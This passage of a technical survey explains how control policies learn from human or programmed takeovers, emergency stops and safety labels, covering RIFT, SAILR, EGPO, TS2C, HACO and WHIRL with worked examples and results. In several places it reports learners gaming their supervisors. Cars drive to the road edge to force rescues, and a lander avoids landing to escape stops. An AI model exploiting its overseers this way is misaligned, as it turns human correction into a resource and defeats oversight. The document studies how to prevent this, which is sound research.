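The new task has the reward ω × r plus an added reward, which in RIFT is −1 for a takeover. The *residual* Q-value, Q_R, is the Q-value for the new task minus ω times the old one. When Li and colleagues write out the update for Q_R, the unknown reward and the unknown state-dependent number both cancel. For RIFT's objective, the update moves Q_R(s, a) toward

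added reward + γ × ω × log Σ π₀(a′|s′) × exp(Q_R(s′, a′)/ω),

and the new policy is

π(a|s) proportional to π₀(a|s) × exp(Q_R(s, a)/ω).

The algorithm starts with the prior's probabilities and shrinks those of actions that lead to takeovers. If only the next step counted, "straight" while drifting would have a Q_R of −1 and the other two actions 0. With ω = 0.5, the probability of "straight" would shrink from 0.3 to about 0.04. Rescaling would then give 0.81 for steering back, 0.05 for going straight and 0.14 for stopping. With ω = 0.1, the probability of "straight" would be close to 0.

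Li and colleagues tested the method with hand-written added rewards, not with takeovers. In a highway simulator, they added a preference for the rightmost lane to a policy trained by imitation. Its average lane position (0 for the leftmost lane, 1 for the rightmost) rose from 0.50 to 0.99, while its success rate on the original driving task fell from 96% to 93%. In a parking task, where the added rule was not to touch the boundaries of the space, a prior policy trained by imitation succeeded 71% of the time and kept to the rule in 11% of episodes. After tuning, these figures were 84% and 66%. A better prior, trained on the true reward, reached 99% and 96%. Li and colleagues say the method's main limitation is its dependence on the prior, which has to give good guidance even in states that only the new policy visits.

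In theory, residual Q-learning should give the same result as adding the prior's log-probability to the reward and running a standard algorithm. But Li and colleagues found that the standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, failed on the parking task.

The takeover penalty doesn't have to be fixed at −1 either. *MEReQ* (2024) infers an unknown added reward from the takeovers, then uses residual Q-learning to tune the prior policy toward it.

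One of two practical problems Pronovost and colleagues faced was how to record an emergency stop. If the algorithm treats a stop as the end of the task, the agent expects no further reward, and this loss outweighs everything else. Even with the takeover penalty set to zero, their lander learned to avoid stops above all else, and its success rate collapsed. They solved this by ending the episode but still counting the estimated value of the state that would have come next.

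The other problem was the prior's log-probability for continuous actions, such as how hard to fire an engine. The standard network gives some of its highest probabilities to extreme actions, even when its preferred action is moderate, and the agent drifted toward these extremes. Pronovost and colleagues replaced the prior with a bell curve of fixed width around its preferred action, which turns the log-probability reward into a penalty on the squared distance from that action. This worked much better, but it discards the prior's confidence, so equally large departures get the same penalty whether the prior was nearly certain or very uncertain.

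### A lander that avoids the ground

The experiments used standard simulated tasks, mainly Lunar Lander, where a small spacecraft has to touch down on a landing area. Every supervisor was a program that could only press the emergency stop. Pronovost and colleagues chose simulation to control exactly when the stops happened, which is difficult with people. Training took 2.5 million steps, so at ten steps a second a person would have had to watch for almost three days without a break.

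They compared RIFT with the same algorithm when ω is zero, and they call that version RLIF. It is a reduced version of the method Luo and colleagues published, because it has no corrections to learn from and no demonstrations in the buffer. Both agents started from the same prior, so the comparison shows whether an agent that trains on takeovers alone keeps the abilities it started with.

In one experiment, the supervisor stopped the lander only when it was descending too fast near the ground. Both agents learned to avoid stops. The agent trained on the penalty alone did so by staying away from the ground, and its behaviour varied a lot between training runs. The RIFT agent learned to land. Similarly, in a running task with a simulated two-legged cheetah, the penalty-only agent bounced up and down and moved forward slowly, while the RIFT agent ran faster.

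In another set of experiments, a single rule determined takeovers in every state. The supervisor stopped the agent when its action's Q-value was more than B below that of the best action, as judged by a fully trained expert. For the lander, Pronovost and colleagues set B to 1 for highly informative supervision, 3 for medium and 5 for low. RIFT did better than the penalty alone across these settings and in two walking and running tasks. Its lead was largest when the takeovers were least informative and the prior was good, as the theory predicts. The best value of ω fell as the takeovers became more informative, but RIFT came close to its best results even when ω varied by a factor of 10 to 100, so it doesn't need careful tuning.

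They then made the supervisor unreliable in three ways. It stopped the lander a fixed number of steps late, missed some necessary stops, or stopped the lander for no reason. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Supervisor | Penalty alone | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 62 | 99 |
| Stops 8 steps late | 27 | 100 |
| Stops 32 steps late | 1 | 99 |
| Misses 90% of the steps that call for a stop | 45 | 99 |
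| Misses 99% | 20 | 95 |
| Stops about 90% of good landings | 67 | 91 |
| Stops about 99% of good landings | 59 | 61 |

The results for the penalty alone are noisy, with margins of about 20 points in most rows, but RIFT's lead is clear in every row except the last. Missed stops do little harm because they only make the average penalty smaller. Needless stops do more harm because each one ends the episode, so the agent seldom sees what comes next. When the supervisor interrupts almost every good landing, RIFT loses its advantage.

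These delays are regular, and the program's judgement is otherwise perfect. A person's delay varies with attention and how sudden the danger is, so the 99s in the table are weaker evidence about human supervisors than they appear.

### Priors that don't help

RIFT can't make up for flaws in the prior that the supervisor doesn't correct. In one experiment, the supervisor stopped the lander only for errors in its horizontal movement. Some RIFT landers crashed into the ground because the supervisor never stopped a fast descent and the imperfect prior did not always prevent one.

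A good prior can also add nothing if it was learned from the same takeovers that RIFT uses. Pronovost and colleagues trained a lander from scratch on the takeover penalty alone and used the result as the prior for RIFT. This prior landed successfully almost half the time, which is better than many priors that a robot might start with, but RIFT hardly changed its success rate. In theory, a prior that gives every action equal probability also adds nothing. In the lane example, "steer back" and "stop" would both score −1.10, and the parked car would again do as well as the good driver.

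## Can safety limits be learned from where people take over?

Pronovost and colleagues need an earlier policy because takeovers leave out much about the task. Often, though, the task is easier to specify than safety. An engineer can reward a car for arriving quickly but cannot list every risky overtake or aggressive lane change. In such cases, takeovers only need to provide the safety signal, either as a penalty or as a limit.

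### A price and a limit

A large enough reward can outweigh a takeover penalty. Suppose the car in the lane example receives a reward of 1 for every step on which it moves and a penalty of 10 for each takeover, which is enough to keep it away from the edge. It then gets a new job with a reward of 30 for each photograph of roadside flowers, which it can take only from the edge. The reward for each trip to the edge now exceeds the penalty, so the car goes there as often as it can and relies on the supervisor to bring it back. A penalty of 40 would stop this, but someone would have to notice the problem and choose a new penalty for every new job.

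A limit consists of a cost function c(s, a), which is 1 for unsafe steps and 0 for all others, and a budget. If the budget is zero, the agent may not go to the edge, however many photographs it could take there. The cost function does not depend on the task, so an engineer can keep it when the reward changes and let training adjust the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty weight, for the new task.

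The hard part is learning the cost function from the supervisor's behaviour. A takeover marks a single moment, often some time after the danger began. The agent has to infer from a limited number of takeovers which other states and actions are unsafe.

### Good enough, bad and preferred

Expert Intervention Learning, the method of Spencer and colleagues, labels the steps that the supervisor let pass as good enough and the last ones before a takeover as bad. From these labels and the corrections, the robot learns a score Q(s, a), and it always takes the action with the lowest score. Despite the letter, this is not a Q-value, because there is no reward to add up. Three inequalities shape the score:

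- Q(s, a) ≤ B for steps that the supervisor let pass,
- Q(s, a) > B for the last steps before a takeover,
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for a correction a and every other action a′ in the same state.

B is an arbitrary threshold, which Spencer and colleagues set to 0. If only the last step before the takeover counts as bad, then in the lane episode "straight" must score at most 0 at the centre and above 0 while drifting. "Steer back" must have the lowest score at the edge and while drifting, where the supervisor used it.

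A learner can rarely satisfy every inequality, so it minimises the amount by which it violates them:

Σ max(0, Q(s, a) − B) over the steps the human let pass
+ Σ max(0, B − Q(s, a)) over the bad steps
+ λ × Σ max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) over the corrections and their alternatives.

If "straight" while drifting scores −0.5, it adds 0.5 to the loss, and training pushes its score up. The weight λ balances the corrections against the other labels, and Spencer and colleagues set it to 1. As written, the loss is zero when every action scores exactly B, so in practice the learner needs a small margin between the scores of good and bad actions.

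As in DAgger, each round adds new data and refits the score to all of it. With enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies has a loss on the states it visits itself that is close to the lowest any fixed choice of weights could have achieved on the collected data. This holds even if the supervisor only presses a stop button and never demonstrates a correction. The guarantee covers only how well the score fits the labels, so its value depends on the quality of the labels and of the features behind the score.

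HG-DAgger has no such guarantee because it learns only from corrections. Spencer and colleagues show this with a learner that first goes left or right. If it goes left, the expert takes over in the next state and demonstrates an action there. HG-DAgger can reach zero loss by copying that action and still go left every time, because it has no data about the first choice.

### Fifteen steps of blame

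Spencer and colleagues tested their method on a one-tenth-scale car. At every step, the car chose among 64 short manoeuvres, each 15 steps or about three metres long. Each manoeuvre's score depended on whether it crossed a boundary, how sharply it turned, how close it came to an obstacle and how far it strayed from a reference path.

The last 15 steps before a takeover count as bad. This number is based on the length of a manoeuvre, since a car that ends up in a bad place has usually been planning to go there for 15 steps. That is much longer than the driver's reaction time, so a slightly late takeover makes little difference. Reaction time would matter more for a slower supervisor or a robot that plans less far ahead. Spencer and colleagues report that a poorly chosen number gradually lowers performance to about HG-DAgger's level.

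The table shows how many steps each method needed before the real car took a sharp right turn without collisions, and how the car drove after 24 rounds.

| Method | Steps driven by the expert | All steps | Jerkiness | Distance to obstacles (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Over 1,680 | Over 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.34 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.44 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.40 |
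| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.68 |

Behavior cloning never learned to avoid collisions. HG-DAgger learned to avoid them in half as many steps as Expert Intervention Learning and kept slightly further from obstacles, but its car weaved because its data came mostly from abrupt recoveries. Expert Intervention Learning also used labels on the other steps, which taught its car to drive more smoothly. In simulation, where a program acted as the expert, Expert Intervention Learning learned faster than the other methods.

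In simulation, Spencer and colleagues also varied how strict the supervisor was. A supervisor who took over too readily kept the car from making informative mistakes, and one who rarely took over gave it too little to learn from. Inconsistent supervision also limited learning. In a racing game, the supervisor was a neural network that often gave very different scores to similar-looking images, and Expert Intervention Learning and HG-DAgger both learned quickly at first but then stopped improving. Novice human supervisors might cause the same problem.

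The car learned the corner and a straight hallway separately, and Spencer and colleagues did not test whether a score learned in one place worked in another. Reusing a score would also be awkward because it mixes the safety limit with the expert's driving preferences, and a new task might need the limit without those preferences.

### From stop signals to dangerous states

Using a fixed window before each takeover assumes that the supervisor's timing is known. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, instead model probabilistically how a supervisor comes to press stop, then use Bayesian inference to work out which states are dangerous.

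The lane example shows how such inference can handle late reactions. Suppose that danger begins either at the edge or as soon as the car drifts, and that the two are equally likely at first. The supervisor stops the car at once with probability 0.7 and one step late with probability 0.3. A stop at the edge is prompt in the first case and late in the second, so one such stop raises the probability that danger begins at the edge from 0.5 to 0.7, and three raise it to 0.93. A single late stop is not enough to determine where danger begins, but the conclusion depends on how well the model describes people's delays.

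*Learning constraints from human stop-feedbacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Poletti, 2022) collected stop signals from 100 volunteers to check the model. *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback* (Tschiatschek, Poletti and Testolin, 2023) reports that the fit was reasonably good. In a simulated environment from OpenAI's Safety Gym, the agent inferred the safety constraints the researchers had imposed. This result doesn't show whether the learned constraints would carry over to a new task.

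Stop signals also have a limit that better timing can't remove. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats a stop as evidence that the trip up to that point was at least as good as the whole trip would have been. A stop therefore compares a trip only with its own continuation. In the lane, a stop shows that halting at the edge is at least as good as carrying on, but not whether weaving is better than parking. The paper proves that, for rewards that are weighted sums of features, comparisons between arbitrary trips can narrow down the possible rewards further than stops can.

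### From labelled segments to a constrained policy

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) collects safety labels after the agent has acted. An evaluator watches a recorded trajectory, the algorithm divides it into segments, and the evaluator labels a segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe step. The agent then has to infer which steps were unsafe.

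The obvious approach multiplies the estimated probabilities that the individual steps are safe, to get the probability that the whole segment is. But the product collapses for long segments. If each of 100 steps is 95% likely to be safe, the product is only 0.6%, and training becomes unstable. Chirra and colleagues instead give every step the label of its segment and train a classifier on single steps. With enough data, the classifier's estimate approaches

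probability that (s, a) is safe = appearances in safe segments / all appearances.

The learned cost is 1 if this value falls below one half and 0 otherwise. Suppose each lane trip forms one segment. The action "straight" while drifting appears in 8 unsafe trips and no safe ones, so its cost is 1. "Straight" at the centre appears in the same 8 unsafe trips and in 12 safe ones, which gives 12/20 = 0.6 and a cost of 0. With only 2 safe trips, the value would be 2/10 = 0.2, so the cost would be 1 and the car would learn to avoid a harmless action.

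An unsafe step always makes its segment unsafe, so the classifier is never trained on it with a safe label. The learned cost can therefore be too high but not too low, and a policy that keeps the learned cost within budget also keeps the true cost within budget. The proof assumes correct labels and data on every state and action, neither of which is guaranteed when a neural network is trained on a finite sample.

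The last step is to train a policy on the task reward and the learned cost together. Chirra and colleagues use PPO, a standard on-policy algorithm, with a Lagrange multiplier. They alternate between collecting trajectories, asking for labels, refitting the cost and improving the policy. To save labour, they show the evaluator only trajectories with enough new states, so requests become less frequent as training goes on.

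In 7 of 11 simulated tasks, the method earned roughly 80% or more of the reward from the best run of the same algorithm given the true cost. In Car Circle, one of the other four tasks, each segment was a whole episode and the learned cost was clearly too high. Raising the budget to compensate improved the reward there, but raising it too much removes the safety guarantee.

Chirra and colleagues also learned a cost with a simple robot called Point, then kept it fixed while training a four-legged robot, Doggo, from scratch on the same task. This worked because they had left out measurements of the robot's own body and kept only those of its surroundings. In a task with obstacles and a cost budget of 40, Doggo earned a reward of 1.20 at a cost of 37 with the learned cost function, compared with 1.45 at a cost of 41 with the true one.

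Labelling segments after the event removes the problem of slow reactions, but each label covers a whole segment without showing which steps were unsafe. In the driving scenarios, an untrained car was so unsafe that nearly every long segment would have been labelled unsafe, so Chirra and colleagues used segments of a single step. They did the same in the obstacle tasks, because the robot touches an obstacle only briefly. A person would find it tedious to judge every step, but in these experiments a program with access to the true cost did all the labelling. *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) addresses the same problem of dividing sparse safety feedback among the steps of a trajectory.

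### When any price works as a limit

Under one condition, a penalty of any size has the effect of a limit. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, prove this for SAILR, an algorithm in which the supervisor is an automatic rule. The rule needs a *backup policy* that can keep the machine safe, even if it is useless at the task. It also needs an estimate D(s, a) of the danger, which is the discounted probability of reaching an unsafe state after taking action a and then following the backup policy. The *advantage* of an action is the danger it adds compared with the backup policy's own choice:

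A(s, a) = D(s, a) − D(s, backup action).

If this exceeds a threshold η, the backup policy takes over.

Suppose the lane's backup policy steers back, and going straight at the edge takes the car off the road. At the edge, "straight" has an advantage of 0.9, so the rule overrides it. While the car is drifting, "straight" has an advantage of 0, because the backup policy can still rescue the car from the edge. On an icy road where that rescue fails 40% of the time, the advantage while drifting is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the takeover comes a step earlier. If the car is already beyond rescue, every action is equally dangerous, so the rule lets the agent act, whereas a rule based on danger alone would override every action.

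For the agent, a takeover ends the trip with a reward of −1. Task rewards are never negative, so the agent always does better by choosing an action that avoids a takeover, if there is one. If every state offers such an action, the best policy never triggers a takeover, however small the penalty. But the lane supervisor in the earlier examples takes over at the edge whatever the car proposes, so no action there avoids a takeover, and the rewards collected on the way could make up for the penalty.

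The guarantee covers the trained policy when it runs without the supervisor. Its loss of reward compared with the best safe policy is

V* − V ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × P + ε.

P is the discounted probability that the best policy would trigger a takeover, and ε is how far training falls short of the best solution to the penalised problem. With γ = 0.9, the largest possible total reward is 10. The agent can lose up to 0.2 plus ε of that if P is 0.01, and up to 5 plus ε if P is 0.25. An overcautious supervisor therefore lowers performance by never letting the agent explore what the best policy would do.

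For safety, the bound is

probability of failure ≤ estimated danger of the backup policy from the start + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε,

where the probability is again discounted and σ limits how far the estimate D can understate the danger. With γ = 0.9, a threshold of 0.05 alone adds 0.5 to the bound, so the guarantee only means much when the threshold is tiny. During training, while the supervisor is active, the same bound holds without ε.

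Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on a simulated point robot that had to circle quickly inside a narrow region, and on a two-legged cheetah that had to keep one part of its body within a height range. On the cheetah, SAILR broke the limit orders of magnitude less often during training than algorithms that used Lagrange multipliers or similar constraints. An intervention rule that looked only one step ahead prevented every violation on the cheetah during training, but the resulting policy was consistently unsafe without the rule. Wagener and colleagues think this happened because the rule left some states without a permitted action. Rules that looked several steps ahead produced policies that stayed safe on their own.

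SAILR gives a −1 penalty only to the overridden action. This suits a rule that checks each action before it runs, but a person who reacts two steps late would penalize an action that may have been harmless. An engineer defines the unsafe states in advance, so the limit isn't learned from people's takeovers. Since the rule depends only on danger, the engineer could keep it and change the reward, but the experiments didn't test this because each robot had a single task.

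### Predicting the next takeover

Rules like SAILR's are hard to write for a robotic hand that picks up small objects. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents WHIRL, a system that learns the supervisor's own rule instead. WHIRL controls a robot arm with a 16-joint hand. The operator takes over with a foot pedal, then moves the arm with a 3D mouse and the hand with a sensor glove. The pedal labels every step as autonomous or under human control.

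WHIRL starts from a policy cloned from 15 to 30 demonstrations and learns small adjustments to it. Alongside, it trains a *world model*, a network that takes the current state and action and predicts what comes next. The model predicts the next state, the reward, whether the episode will end, and the probability that the human will be in control at the next step. Among other things, the policy then learns to maximise

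predicted reward − probability of ending − 0.4 × probability of human control − uncertainty.

WHIRL uses the takeover prediction only in this objective, not in the Q-values. Yin and colleagues argue that the prediction reflects the operator's habits as well as real danger, and that including it in the reward would spread those habits through all the value estimates. Leaving it out avoids this but gives the policy less warning. On the icy road, RLIF's penalty propagates back to the centre of the lane, where the car can still avoid trouble. WHIRL predicts takeovers only one step ahead, so it would discourage "straight" only when the car was already drifting. The policy can also outweigh the takeover penalty with enough predicted reward, although an engineer could reuse the separate part of the model that makes the prediction.

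The table shows successes in trials without takeovers. The version without human help learned its adjustments from the task reward alone.

| Task | Cloned policy | No human help | Takeovers, no world model | WHIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 20/30 | 25/30 | 25/30 | 30/30 |
| Pick up a LEGO piece | 19/30 | 24/30 | 23/30 | 29/30 |
| Pick and place | 13/30 | 19/30 | 18/30 | 27/30 |
| Open a drawer | 11/20 | 14/20 | 15/20 | 19/20 |
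| Open a drawer, place an object, close it | 7/20 | 13/20 | 12/20 | 17/20 |

Without the world model, takeovers added nothing to final success. WHIRL beat the version without the model on every task, though the difference on the two drawer tasks could be chance. On the simpler drawer task, the operator controlled 1.8% of steps at the end of training with WHIRL and 11.3% without the model. Yin and colleagues also tested a version that kept the world model but removed the takeover prediction from the policy's objective. The operator's share of steps fell more slowly on both tasks where they tried this. This suggests that the prediction saves the operator's time, but the comparison did not measure success.

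WHIRL does not correct for late reactions. The operator pressed the pedal when the robot was about to leave its workspace, or after it had dropped the object or lost its grip. The model therefore learns when this operator steps in, which can be well after the mistake. Its labels also cover the whole recovery, so some good corrective actions are labeled as leading to human control.

A single operator, who knew which method was running, supervised one training run per method and task. The tests varied the positions of objects within the training area but included no new objects, layouts or tasks. Yin and colleagues warn that recalibration might be necessary for an operator who is much more or less cautious.

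## How did expert guidance and human copilots train simulated drivers?

WHIRL's operator had to watch the robot throughout training, which limits how many runs researchers can compare. A trained policy can instead supervise for hundreds of thousands of steps. In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) used such a policy to protect a simulated car while it learned. Some of the same researchers later tested supervision by a teacher that drove badly and by a person.

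These experiments mainly used MetaDrive, a driving simulator that can generate unlimited maps with junctions, traffic, cones and broken-down vehicles, so researchers can train on some maps and test on others. The car senses its own motion, the route and 240 distances to nearby objects, and it controls steering, acceleration and braking. It earns reward for progress along the route and 20 more for arriving. Each collision adds 1 to a separate safety cost.

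### A guardian that was itself a trained policy

In Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO), the supervisor is a *guardian* made up of an expert policy and a gate. The expert was a neural network, not a person. To train it, Peng and colleagues used a version of PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, doubled the collision cost and added penalties for dangerous actions.

At each step, the gate checks how probable the learner's proposed action is under the expert's policy. If this probability is at least η, the car carries out the action. Otherwise, the expert chooses the action instead. Suppose the lane car is drifting and the expert would steer back with probability 0.9, stop with 0.09 and go straight with 0.01. With η = 0.05, the learner may steer back or stop, but if it proposes going straight, the expert chooses instead.

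The gate measures disagreement with the expert rather than danger, so it can also override a harmless action that the expert would seldom choose. Still, the car trained with EGPO's gate completed 85% of its test drives, compared with 57% for a car trained with a rule that triggered a takeover when the car came too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road.

Peng and colleagues prove a limit on the danger during training. Let ε be the highest probability that the expert's own action is unsafe at any step, and let K be the size of the largest set of actions that the gate permits in any state. The expected discounted number of unsafe steps is then at most

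ε/(1 − γ) × (1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ)).

The factor ε/(1 − γ) is the upper bound on danger when the expert drives alone. With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, η = 0.05 and K = 1, the bracket is 1 + 20 + 99 = 120, so the theorem's bound is 120 times as high as the expert's. The proof also assumes that the learner's probability density never exceeds 1, which is false when the policy concentrates its probability on a narrow range of steering angles. The measured collisions are better evidence of safety than the theorem.

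### Values for actions that never ran

The learner trains with soft actor-critic on a replay buffer that includes the expert's steps. Since the rejected actions never ran, the network may overestimate their value, with no experience to correct the error.

Researchers in *offline* reinforcement learning, which trains on a fixed set of recordings, face the same problem. *Conservative Q-learning* is one of their solutions. It lowers the estimated values of actions that the learner would choose and raises those of actions in the recordings. EGPO applies this to the steps that the expert controlled, by adding a term to the usual temporal-difference loss:

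β × (average Q of the learner's actions − average Q of the expert's actions).

The weight β is 3. Suppose the network assigns a value of 12 to the learner's action, "straight", and 10 to the expert's action, "steer back". The term is then 3 × (12 − 10) = 6, and training shrinks it by lowering the first value and raising the second. Without this term, success fell from 85% to 80%, but results varied by 5 to 8 points between runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

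### A budget for takeovers

The learner could collect reward by letting the expert rescue it again and again, like the always-straight car in the lane example. To prevent this, EGPO sets a budget of 20 takeover steps for each episode of up to 1,500 steps. A second network estimates how many takeover steps will follow each action, and a Lagrange multiplier λ sets how heavily that estimate counts against the reward.

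The standard gradual adjustment of λ responds late and often overshoots. EGPO uses a PID controller, which also responds to the current excess over the budget and to how quickly that excess is changing. If the expert controls 60 steps of an episode, the excess is 40. The controller multiplies this by 5 and immediately adds 200 to λ. This addition disappears as soon as takeovers are back within the budget. With the standard adjustment, training was unstable and the success rate fell to 67%.

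Removing the budget altogether had a much larger effect. The learner headed straight for the edge of the road, so the expert had to take over constantly. When the learner drove alone, it left the road every time and never reached its destination.

The table shows how the cars drove without the guardian on 50 new maps, after training on 100 others. EGPO's figures are averages over five runs of about 200,000 steps, or 11 hours of driving. The three methods marked "expert data" learned from 250,000 steps of the expert's driving.

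| Method | Return | Cost per episode | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert policy | 392 | 1.26 | 86 |
| EGPO | 388 | 0.56 | 85 |
| Conservative Q-learning, expert data | 374 | 0.24 | 72 |
| Soft actor-critic, collisions penalised | 346 | 8.68 | 68 |
| DAgger, expert data | 346 | 0.67 | 66 |
| Soft actor-critic, Lagrange multiplier | 334 | 2.21 | 65 |
| Behavioural cloning, expert data | 362 | 0.13 | 57 |

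EGPO matched the expert's success rate with fewer collisions, and it had almost no collisions during training. The cloned car was even safer, but it averaged only 15 km/h, compared with 27.5 km/h for EGPO.

EGPO also did fairly well when Peng and colleagues set the task reward to zero. The car learned only from the takeovers and the expert's actions, and it still succeeded 79% of the time.

### A teacher that drives badly

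These results depend on a good expert. When Peng and colleagues used two earlier versions of their expert, which succeeded on 60% and 30% of test drives, the learner had more collisions in training and ended up with a lower return.

The gate is part of the problem. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car stuck behind a slow vehicle. The student tries to overtake, but its cautious teacher would stay behind. A gate that compares their actions overrides the student every time, so the student never learns that overtaking would have been better.

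Their method, Teacher-Student Shared Control (TS2C), compares values instead. The teacher takes over if

V(s) − Q(s, student's action) > ε,

where V(s) is the total reward the teacher expects if it drives from state s onward, and Q is the total if the student's action runs once and the teacher drives from then on. The threshold ε is 1.2. Suppose V is 50. If the student starts to overtake and the teacher would then drop back, the detour might reduce the total to 49.5, and the teacher lets it pass. If the student swerves toward another car and the total drops to 20, the teacher takes over. The threshold matters because Q assumes that the cautious teacher will finish whatever the student starts, which can make a good manoeuvre look slightly bad. RLIF's simulated supervisor used a similar comparison.

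Xue and colleagues prove that, with a gate that compares actions, the return during training stays within a certain distance of the teacher's, above as well as below. With the value gate, only the lower limit remains:

return during training ≥ teacher's return − (1 − b) × ε/(1 − γ),

where b, between 0 and 1, is a weighted takeover rate. With ε = 1.2 and γ = 0.99, the loss could be as high as 120. That is a loose guarantee, since a good drive in MetaDrive earns less than 400 even before discounting. A matching limit on collisions becomes weaker as the student outperforms the teacher.

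The teacher first drives 50,000 steps with some random noise, and ten networks learn to estimate these values from the results. The teacher also takes over when the networks disagree strongly, because the car is then probably in an unfamiliar situation. The student learns from the task reward, with 1 subtracted on the step before each takeover. This penalty discourages the student from causing takeovers. Fewer takeovers also make the states in the buffer more like those the student will meet on its own.

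Xue and colleagues tested TS2C on MetaDrive with good, mediocre and poor teachers, taken from different stages of one PPO training run. The student reached about the same level with each teacher within 200,000 steps. The mediocre and poor teachers limited EGPO's performance, and EGPO had more collisions during training than TS2C. TS2C also did badly when Xue and colleagues gave it a gate that compared actions, so the choice of gate accounts for much of the difference.

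EGPO's gate also depends on how random the teacher is. A teacher trained by soft actor-critic varied its actions less than the PPO teacher, so most of the student's actions were improbable under its policy. It took over often, and EGPO did very poorly. In all three simulated robot tasks, TS2C beat soft actor-critic, while EGPO did best on a pendulum with a single control but struggled with hopping and walking.

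TS2C needs a task reward to compute its value estimates. Every teacher in its experiments was a program, so the results don't show whether people's takeovers depend on estimated value in the same way.

### A person in the guardian's place

Peng and colleagues had already tried EGPO in a pilot with one human supervisor and one map. After 15,000 steps, the car succeeded in 90% of its drives. Soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier needed 185,000 steps to reach 94%.

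Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, developed this into a method called HACO, which uses no task reward. The person watches the car on a screen, with their hands on a steering wheel. They press a paddle beside the wheel to take over, then drive with the wheel and pedals. The learner's policy maximises the average of

Q(s, a) + entropy − Q_int(s, a).

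Q is a proxy value that reflects the person's preferences. For every step under human control, training lowers the value of the agent's rejected action and raises the value of the human's action, using the same conservative term as EGPO. A temporal-difference update without the reward then spreads these values to other states.

The entropy term rewards the agent for varying its actions. An agent that explored little would rarely visit states with high proxy values, so the update could seldom propagate those values back to earlier steps. Human takeovers keep the exploration within acceptable limits.

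Q_int is the discounted cost of the takeovers that the agent can expect to cause. Without it, the agent exploits the person as it exploited EGPO's expert. HACO assigns high values to human actions, and the agent can reach them by driving badly enough to make the person take over. When Li and colleagues removed Q_int, the car drove straight toward the edge of the road and never completed a test drive. Unlike EGPO, HACO gives the cost a fixed weight, with no budget or multiplier.

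### A price that depends on disagreement

The cost of a takeover is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the agent's action and the human's:

C = 1 − (a_agent · a_human) / (|a_agent| × |a_human|).

An action is a pair of numbers, one for steering and one for the pedals. If the person brakes hard (0, −1) when the agent would have accelerated (0, 0.5), the two actions point in opposite directions and the cost is 2. If the agent would have turned the wheel without touching the pedals, the cost is 1. If it would have only braked, as the person did, the cost is 0.

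Varying the penalty allows for slow human reactions. By the time the person takes over, the agent may already be correcting its mistake, and a constant penalty would then punish the right action. When Li and colleagues tried a constant penalty of 1, the car learned to stay at its starting point. They ran this test only once.

HACO assigns a cost only to the first step of a takeover, because that is when the person rejects the agent's action. On later steps of the takeover, the person is already driving, so the agent's proposed actions have no effect. The temporal-difference update for Q_int passes the cost back to earlier steps.

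The cosine ignores the size of an action, though. An agent that would have braked with a tenth of the necessary force gets no penalty, because the direction was right. When the agent is already correcting a mistake, the low penalty avoids punishing the correction, but it also leaves little to pass back to the earlier wrong action. In the lane example, a car that repeatedly goes to the edge gets no penalty as long as it proposes steering back when it gets there, even though the person has to take over each time.

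In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) found that late takeovers also hurt imitation learning, with policies learning less from them than from prompt ones. To correct for this, they ask the supervisor afterwards roughly how late each takeover was and use the answer to help infer which earlier actions were costly. They did not test HACO.

### Fifty minutes of supervision

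Li and colleagues trained on 50 MetaDrive maps and tested on 50 others. Each HACO run took about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps, and the person drove for about 8,300 of those steps. The table compares HACO with other methods. "Training cost" counts safety violations throughout training, and the last three columns describe test drives without a supervisor.

| Method | Training steps | Training cost | Return | Cost per episode | Success (%) |
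|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | – | – | 358 | 0.16 | 98 |
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 349 | 0.79 | 83 |
| Soft actor-critic, collisions penalised | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 387 | 0.73 | 82 |
| Soft actor-critic, Lagrange multiplier | 1,000,000 | 1,840 | 352 | 0.72 | 73 |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 50,000 | 77 | 300 | 3.39 | 64 |
| Conservative Q-learning, recordings | 36,000 | – | 156 | 6.82 | 11 |
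| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 112 | 2.38 | 4 |
| Behavioural cloning, recordings | 36,000 | – | 102 | 1.00 | 1 |

HACO matched the success rate of the best reinforcement learning method with about a thirtieth of the steps and a ninetieth of the safety violations. Its car was more cautious than those trained with a reward, and it often yielded at junctions. Li and colleagues attribute this to the supervisors, who usually slowed the car down to rescue it.

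Conservative Q-learning did far worse here than in the EGPO experiments, where it had seven times as much data, all from a trained policy. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) reports a similarly low 9% for the same algorithm on 50,000 steps of human driving. So the conservative term alone does not explain HACO's success, and the person's responses to the agent's own mistakes seem to matter more.

The evidence from human participants is limited. Each experiment had one participant, and Li and colleagues ran HACO three times but HG-DAgger and Intervention Weighted Regression only once each. Results also depended heavily on how the person supervised. In a single run where they took over less often and drove for longer each time, success fell to 40%.

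In CARLA, a car trained with HACO in one town for 8,000 steps, or about ten minutes, succeeded 35% of the time when tested in another town. PPO needed 500,000 steps to reach the same rate and had about seven times as many safety violations in the test. Because the success rate is low, this is better evidence that HACO learns quickly than that it drives well.

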